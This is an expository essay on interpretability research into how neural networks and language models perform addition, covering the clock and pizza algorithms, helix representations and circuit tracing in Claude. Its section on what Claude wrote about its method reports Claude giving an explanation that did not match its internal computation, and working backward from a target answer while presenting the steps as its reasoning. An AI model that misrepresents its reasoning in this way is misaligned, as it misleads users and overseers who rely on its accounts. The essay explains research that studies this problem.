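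Zhong and colleagues gave the name "clock" to the method Nanda's group had found, and "pizza" to the method used by the networks with fixed attention. The pizza networks also put the numbers on a circle, but they then take the midpoint between the two numbers being added. For 7 and 8, at 210 and 240 degrees, the midpoint is at an angle of 225 degrees. Doubling this gives 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, so the answer is 3. For 1 and 2, the midpoint is at 45 degrees, which doubles to 90, so the answer is again 3. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the pizza.

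Doubling an angle in this way requires no multiplication of the inputs. Two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can produce an absolute value, because one can pass on x when it is positive and the other −x when x is negative. The network can then use the approximation

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|.

At 225 degrees this gives 0.707 − 0.707 = 0, which is exactly right. At 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71.

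The pizza method, unlike the clock method, has trouble with pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles still got them all right.

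The pizza formula also fitted the first network better. With one circle at a time, it accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the clock formula accounted for about 75%.

### What differed between the networks

The two networks in the main comparison had the same task, update rule and share of the addition table, but their architectures differed because one had fixed attention. The comparison therefore does not show that one complete training procedure can lead to two algorithms.

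Zhong and colleagues then varied the proportion of attention that was ordinary rather than fixed from 0 to 1, the width from 32 to 512, and the depth from one layer to four. One-layer networks of a given width usually learned the pizza algorithm when attention was mostly fixed and the clock algorithm when it was mostly ordinary, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, this change came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention.

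There is weaker evidence that the random start alone can decide between the two. Zhong and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of width 1,024 and found a pizza "after several tries". This suggests that other starts gave something else, but they did not report what.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. The numbers formed circles clean enough to pass the researchers' test in only about 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Other networks had numbers along lines or on curves in three dimensions, and still got every test sum right. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

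### Filling in the account

By listing the neurons' outputs for every input, Zhong and colleagues had mostly confirmed that the neurons doubled the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) set out to explain how the neurons do this. It described them as carrying out numerical integration, adding up many small contributions to approximate a smooth curve.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the neurons combine in a network without attention. Each neuron votes for the right answer, but also adds errors that depend on where its wave starts. If the starting points are spread evenly round the circle, most of the errors cancel. For an idealised network that squares its sums, they proved that the score of c is proportional to

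−1 + p/2 (if c = a + b) + p/4 (if c = 2a) + p/4 (if c = 2b),

where p is the size of the dial. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The runners-up are 6 and 10, twice each of the inputs, with 4.75, and every other answer scores −1. Nobody would guess from the task that 6 and 10 should do better than 7 and 9.

He and colleagues also changed a real network after training. Its neurons had learned with the usual operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the researchers replaced this operation with |x| or x², the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. This fits their explanation, in which the votes depend on the part of the operation that treats x and −x alike, because x and x³ have no such part.

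### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one general plan, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer on a twelve-hour dial leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder means the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9, and the second means it is 3, 7 or 11, so it must be 3.

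The numbers 59 and 113 are prime, so they cannot be split up in this way. But each frequency still picks out a group of likely answers, those where its wave is high, and the groups for several frequencies have only the right answer in common. On this view, clocks and pizzas carry out the same plan in different ways, much as two programs can do the same search but store their lists differently.

The plan also helps to explain why the networks need so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with a probability of at least one half, for the right answer to beat every other by more than 0.1·m if

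m > 2 ln n / (ln(π/0.1) − 1),

where n is the size of the dial. For 113 this gives four frequencies, and Nanda's five networks used between three and five. A dial ten times as large would need only six.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the clock does not arise naturally. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from Zhong's group and examined what reached the first layer of neurons. In both, the inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints do. Completed clock arithmetic would have given a thin circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons in the two designs also had nearly the same distribution of peaks.

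This is good evidence that the two designs share more than their names suggest, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. With one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain distances between the two numbers, while the clock network's did not depend on the distance. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, one still needs to know which kind it is. Researchers now largely agree that these networks use waves at a few frequencies, at least when the network learns its own representation of the numbers. Whether the networks use one algorithm or several depends partly on how much detail an algorithm should include.

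A network with one hidden layer and a fixed representation of the numbers learns every possible frequency, about half as many as there are numbers. If it has another layer or learns its own representation, it uses only a handful. McCracken and colleagues can produce this change at will but do not know why it happens.

### Whether a theory of training could have predicted this

Nanda and colleagues had the training code, the full addition table and every weight before they knew the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as complete knowledge of Marr's bottom level without an understanding of the system. The top level was just as clear, since the task was modular addition. Only the middle level, the algorithm, was missing, and researchers worked it out by examining the trained network.

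Someone who thinks understanding the training procedure is enough can reply that the theory was not ready. The code, the data and the starting weights determine the algorithm, so a good enough theory should predict it without anyone looking inside the network. Several derivations now support part of this reply.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), published in the same month as Nanda's paper, gave explicit formulas for wave-shaped weights that get every sum right, and reported that training produces roughly these weights. But the formulas do not explain why training leads to this solution rather than one of the many others. Two and a half years later, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still called a precise theoretical explanation an open problem, and offered a theory that predicts the waves in a simplified network.

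He and colleagues explained how each neuron ends up with one frequency. Its random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the frequencies compete. In the version of the equations that Wang and colleagues give, a frequency has three parts in each neuron, one for each input and one for the output. Each part grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks it. If the three parts line up and have equal strength x, then

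rate of growth = C·x² − λ·x,

where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the task and the neuron's operation. Take C = 1 and λ = 0.1. A frequency that starts at 0.05 shrinks, because 0.0025 − 0.005 is negative. One that starts at 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.02, and one that starts at 0.3 grows at 0.06, three times as fast with only one and a half times the strength. A small early lead therefore decides the winner. This explains why Nanda's networks could share a method but use different frequencies.

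He and colleagues described the weights as waves from the outset because others had found waves in trained networks. Wang and colleagues derived the waves from the table of sums. If we fix a and let b run round the dial, the answers also run round the dial, shifted by a. Waves are special because shifting one changes its starting point but keeps its frequency. Each frequency therefore develops independently in the main terms of the training equations.

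They tested these simplified equations on sums modulo 7 with 50 neurons. About half of the neurons settled on a frequency, and the equations correctly predicted which one for 93% of those. Only three different frequencies are possible modulo 7, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

Their best evidence comes from a different task, applying XOR to the binary digits of two numbers from 0 to 63. The same reasoning predicted patterns made of 1s and −1s instead of smooth waves, and trained networks developed these patterns. The reply depends on a case like this, where the theory gave the form of the weights from the data alone.

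The theory describes only two-layer networks without attention, so it does not cover the network that Nanda and colleagues examined. Its equations also leave out terms that become important as the weights grow, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it holds throughout training. To predict which frequencies will dominate, they need the starting weights as well as the recipe. For XOR, they predicted the patterns in the weights but did not set out every step from those patterns to an answer.

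It is also unclear how much gradient descent explains the wave-shaped weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) used another training method and got them again, so the structure of the task may matter more than the details of the update rule.

The training procedure, including the random starting weights, determines the algorithm, but people who knew the procedure still did not know what the algorithm was. Theorists can now get part of the way from the procedure to the algorithm, but this requires work beyond writing the training code. The theory of bias in coin tosses came before the count, whereas researchers found the waves in modular addition first, and it took more than three years to derive them from the table of sums.

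## Addition in language models: what has been traced and what has not

Unlike a network trained only on sums, a language model learns addition from text that happens to contain sums, and it uses the same weights for French, chess and everything else. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Their employer, Anthropic, released this commercial model in October 2024. One of their test questions was 36 + 59.

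### A readable substitute

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Lindsey's team therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million units called features, to copy the neurons' output while keeping most features at zero. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

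Some features are very specific. Gyges describes one that became active when Claude discussed the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers fixed it at a high value, Claude talked about the bridge whether or not that made sense.

For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later one. This gives a graph of influences that leads from the words of the question to the answer. The full graph is too big to read, but in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that they can usually drop nine-tenths of the items in a graph and lose only about a fifth of the behaviour it explains. They then group the remaining features by hand.

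The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the same features in Claude itself. They gave Claude a sentence that ended "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, Claude answered "Sacramento".

### Rough size and last digit

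For 36 + 59, the graph split into parallel paths. On one path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers led to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths joined at the end to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. The tens digits alone can't give an estimate that close, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. People choose between them by checking whether to carry a 1 from the units column. Claude's rough path already partly accounted for the units, so it did not need a separate carrying step.

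The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature is active if its score is high enough, and the score is the sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If we call the score s and count the feature as active when s is above 0, then

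s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4),

because both sides add up the same four parts. A feature that recognised every sum equal to 5 would need two positive scores on the left. At least one score on the right would then have to be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can recognise a total in one step, for much the same reason that no single unit can compute XOR.

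The researchers tested the two paths by reversing features in Claude. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, Claude answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The experiments support the division into two paths, but the researchers could not predict every answer from that division.

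Better evidence that Claude had not just memorised the sum comes from other kinds of text. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude predicted that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude gave the year as 1998.

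### What Claude wrote about its method

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the one-word answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no carrying.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch to Claude having learned to add and to describe addition in different ways. People's written explanations of sums often include carrying the one, so a model trained to continue such text will produce the same description. Training also shaped the weights that produce the answer, but nothing in training required the description to match the calculation.

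In this case Claude answered first and explained afterwards. If it had written out the columns before answering, later forward passes would have taken those digits as input and might have used them. But written working isn't always reliable either. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, describes a calculation in which Claude started from the number it was supposed to reach and then worked out steps that would lead there, though someone who read only the steps would think they came first.

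### Angles or rules of thumb

Researchers outside Anthropic had already been arguing about how language models add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts their work into two camps, one finding that the models use an algorithm and the other that they use a collection of rules of thumb. The main papers in this dispute studied nearly the same models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

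Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that these models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles. Going up by 2 takes a number once round the first circle, and the others take 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a coiled spring, so they called the whole arrangement a generalised helix. To add two numbers, a model could add their angles, as the small networks did for modular addition:

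| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What the total implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

As in the small networks, the circles provide complementary information. Neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the last circle, so a slightly inaccurate angle there gives only the answer's rough size. The circle of 10 gives the last digit but does not distinguish 85 from 95.

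To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, changed the first number, and then put back the internal activity for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Putting back only the activity predicted by their helix formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. The formula did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

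In GPT-J, attention steps in layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use the identities for adding angles. They had good evidence for what goes into this central step and what comes out of it, but they could not find that calculation in the network.

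In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most arithmetic, and that each one responds to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. The correct answer gets the highest score because many of these neurons each raise its score a little.

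Nikankin's team was able to sort 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums where that rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other sums. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised answers.

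The researchers also tried to explain the model's mistakes. They expected fewer rules to apply to sums it got wrong than to sums it got right, but slightly more did. Those rules gave less total support to the right answer.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. If a neuron is active whenever the sum ends in 5, we can describe its activity as a rule of thumb or as a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude that fit both descriptions, and others that waves describe badly, such as a feature for sums that begin with 9.

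Researchers still disagree about whether the rules are unrelated, as Nikankin's team think, or parts of one method. Changing all the waves together, by amounts calculated from the angles, should produce a predictable new answer if the rules are parts of one method, but not if they are unrelated.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that the model represents the months in a circle. Since small networks add on a circle, the obvious guess was that the model moves six places round the circle of months.

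The guess was wrong, because the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then turns 14 into February. When the researchers put the relevant internal activity from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114.

This also showed that the model sometimes adds correctly but then fails to convert the total to a month. When asked for twenty months after October, it got the month wrong, but the same transplant produced 30, the correct total of 20 and 10. Across the months questions that the model got wrong, 63% of the transplants produced the right total.

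The model did most of its adding with 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. When Feucht's team removed them, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When the team instead removed all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and the neurons in each group together push towards the right position on that group's circle. The group for 2 has just two neurons, which separate odd sums from even ones. Without them, the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

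The team then learned the directions of the waves from ordinary sums and used them to change the model's answers to questions about months. March is month 3, so four months later is month 7, July. Setting the waves to their values for 6 should change the answer to June. Changes of this kind generally worked, as expected if the model uses the same method for sums and months. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times as strong as usual, so other parts of the network probably carry some of the same information.

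Kantamneni and Tegmark were right that waves do the adding in this model, where single neurons also look like simple rules, as Nikankin's team said. Feucht's team did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February, and they do not assume that other models add the same way.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports finding the kinds of addition features that Anthropic had described, including one for the last digit of the sum, in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B itself. Such features are therefore not artifacts of Anthropic's substitute model.

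### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They published the successes, and they think even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the substitute is an imperfect copy. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reproduced the neurons' output with an error of 21.7%. Ameisen's team also built a substitute for a much smaller model with 18 layers and ran it in place of the neurons. It predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the cases they tested. They left out words that the original could easily predict.

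To study one prompt, the researchers correct the substitute by adding back its error at each layer. The corrected substitute gives exactly the original output, but the corrections are numbers that nobody has explained. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled capital letters and Claude refused. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers could not trace how Claude had recognised the request.

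The substitute also takes the attention steps from the original without explaining them. Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, from three possible years for the end of the Second World War. The graph led back to the letter B in the question but did not show how Claude had identified 1945 as correct.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found that each feature was active in only some of them. Larger substitutes tended to have narrower features.

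A more worrying problem is that the substitute can get the right answer by a method the original model doesn't use. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* reports an experiment on a toy model whose method the researchers already knew. (A cross-layer transcoder is the kind of substitute that Anthropic used.) The toy model worked in several steps, but the substitute replaced them with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Keeping most features at zero makes a substitute readable, but it can also encourage these shortcuts. A substitute with the same fault could have linked Dallas directly to Austin and left out Texas. Anthropic's experiment with California is good evidence against that, because it changed the original model's answer, but researchers can't run such an experiment for every link in a graph.

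Other groups can now at least check the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe public versions that work on several small open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### What a complete account would have to contain

Philosophers of science such as Carl Craver expect a mechanistic explanation to identify a mechanism's parts, what each part does and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. They also expect that changing a part will have the effect the explanation predicts. In their paper on explanation in interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise ask for causal explanations that an experiment could prove wrong.

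The account of 36 + 59 in Claude partly meets this standard. It identifies parts and describes what they do, but those parts belong to the substitute, not Claude itself. It doesn't explain why attention moved each number to the place where the model used it. One of the two predictions about the last digit was right, and the other was off by one.

An explanation also has to use parts of a useful size. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the example of a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an explanation in terms of quantum fields would not help them. A list of Claude's multiplications would be accurate but just as unhelpful.

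The same page, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns about advanced AI, uses Deep Blue to set a much higher standard. Deep Blue's engineers knew that each number in it meant only one thing. Transluce's demonstration with 9.11 and 9.9 fell well short of that standard, because the researchers did not know the full role of any position they suppressed. The institute puts interpretability at less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had. It admits that it did not calculate this figure, and nobody has a scale for measuring such understanding.

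For addition, some features come closer to the standard. Ameisen's team recorded each feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which fully describes when the feature is active within that set. But the feature for 6 + 9 also responds to astronomical tables and journal citations, and nobody has a full list of such cases.

An explanation should also account for most of the behaviour. Researchers can measure this by keeping the parts they have explained and removing or replacing the rest:

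| Model | What the researchers kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small network for modular addition | Five waves in the output scores | Loss on new sums fell by 70% |
| GPT-J | 1% of its neurons | 80% of sums right |
| GPT-J | The same 1%, with formulas in place of their real inputs | About three-quarters as good as with the real inputs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 neurons in layer 18, and all other layers | 86% of sums right, down from 95% |

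The small network did better with only the explained part, which is about as good a result as this kind of test can give. The language models did worse, so their explanations are incomplete. The Llama test also covered only one layer, because the rest of the network was still in place and could contribute to the answer. Feucht's team think they missed some neurons with longer waves, because most of the new mistakes were in sums of two large numbers.

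High scores alone would not show how Llama adds, because a printed table of the 10,000 answers would be correct for every sum without explaining Llama's method.

### Settling for partial findings

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition that found the five waves, no longer expects anyone to explain a large model this thoroughly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead and that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what these models are thinking.

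In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had changed its goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem and trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. It recommends developing more complicated methods only when the simple ones fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported this with Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested, in which pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction worked better than complex methods.

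Reading a model's written reasoning can be useful even if it sometimes misleads, as with Claude's story about carrying the 1, provided that someone measures how often this happens. The stand-in tasks are one way to measure it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, so it will often lose to methods that need fewer if people measure only results. The research that survives will then be whatever scored well, which may not have taught people anything. This seems a fair warning. Tyre engineers got good brakes from a fitted curve, but physicists had to study rubber for its own sake to learn why it grips. The detailed work has continued, however. Feucht's team published their account of the 28 neurons in May 2026, months after Nanda's announcement, though the model they studied is from 2024 and small by commercial standards.

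### Whether a shorter description exists

Nanda's doubts are mostly practical, but Gyges raises a more basic one. If training made a network so efficient that nothing in it was wasted, no description shorter than the network itself could correctly explain what it does. For a large network, nobody could take in a description that long.

Most possible files have no shorter description. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one file in 500 can have one. If trained weights were like a random file, looking for a summary of them would be hopeless.

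In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram reaches a similar conclusion from systems simple enough to draw. One is a grid of black and white cells. Each cell's colour is set by the cells just above it, using one of two fixed rules, and "training" decides which rule each cell uses. The goal was a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram repeatedly changed the rule for one randomly chosen cell and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

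This worked, and different random changes led to different solutions. In most of them Wolfram could see no mechanism, just a complicated pattern that happened to last for 50 steps. A person could make a simple solution by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the random search usually missed it. Wolfram thinks neural networks are similar, and that researchers will find short explanations only in limited "pockets". Elsewhere he calls the computation irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it does is to run it.

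Modular addition is a good test of this view. Before anyone found the waves, the network would have looked as shapeless as Wolfram's grids, but its method can be written in one line of trigonometry. Failing to see a mechanism in a picture is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. *Assign and Add* (2026) also reports waves in a small model that adds plain numbers or variables that stand for them. The input to each neuron was almost exactly the sum of two waves, one for each number.

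Wolfram's search kept any change that did no harm, however complicated the result, whereas those small networks found the general method only when something in their training, such as weight decay, favoured small weights. Llama could lose more than 99% of the neurons in one layer and still get most sums right, so today's networks are not free of waste, though Gyges's argument requires them to be.

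These successes all involve arithmetic, though, which researchers chose partly because they already knew it has short methods. Across a wider range of prompts, Lindsey and colleagues most consistently found "massive complexity", even in fairly simple cases. They think only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model faithfully. This is roughly what Wolfram and Gyges would expect, but imperfect tools would also make a model look more complicated than it is.

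Some of what a language model learns cannot be reduced to a short rule. Nothing about Texas implies that its capital is Austin, so a full account of the model's knowledge needs a separate entry for each such fact. The networks that memorised random labels are the extreme case, because there was no rule to find. A long list need not be mysterious, however, since people can quickly learn to look things up in an encyclopaedia despite its length.

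It is harder to know what to expect when a model writes poetry, which involves neither listing facts nor following a known method of calculation. Lindsey's team gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether their tools had missed a plan in the others or Claude had written those without one.
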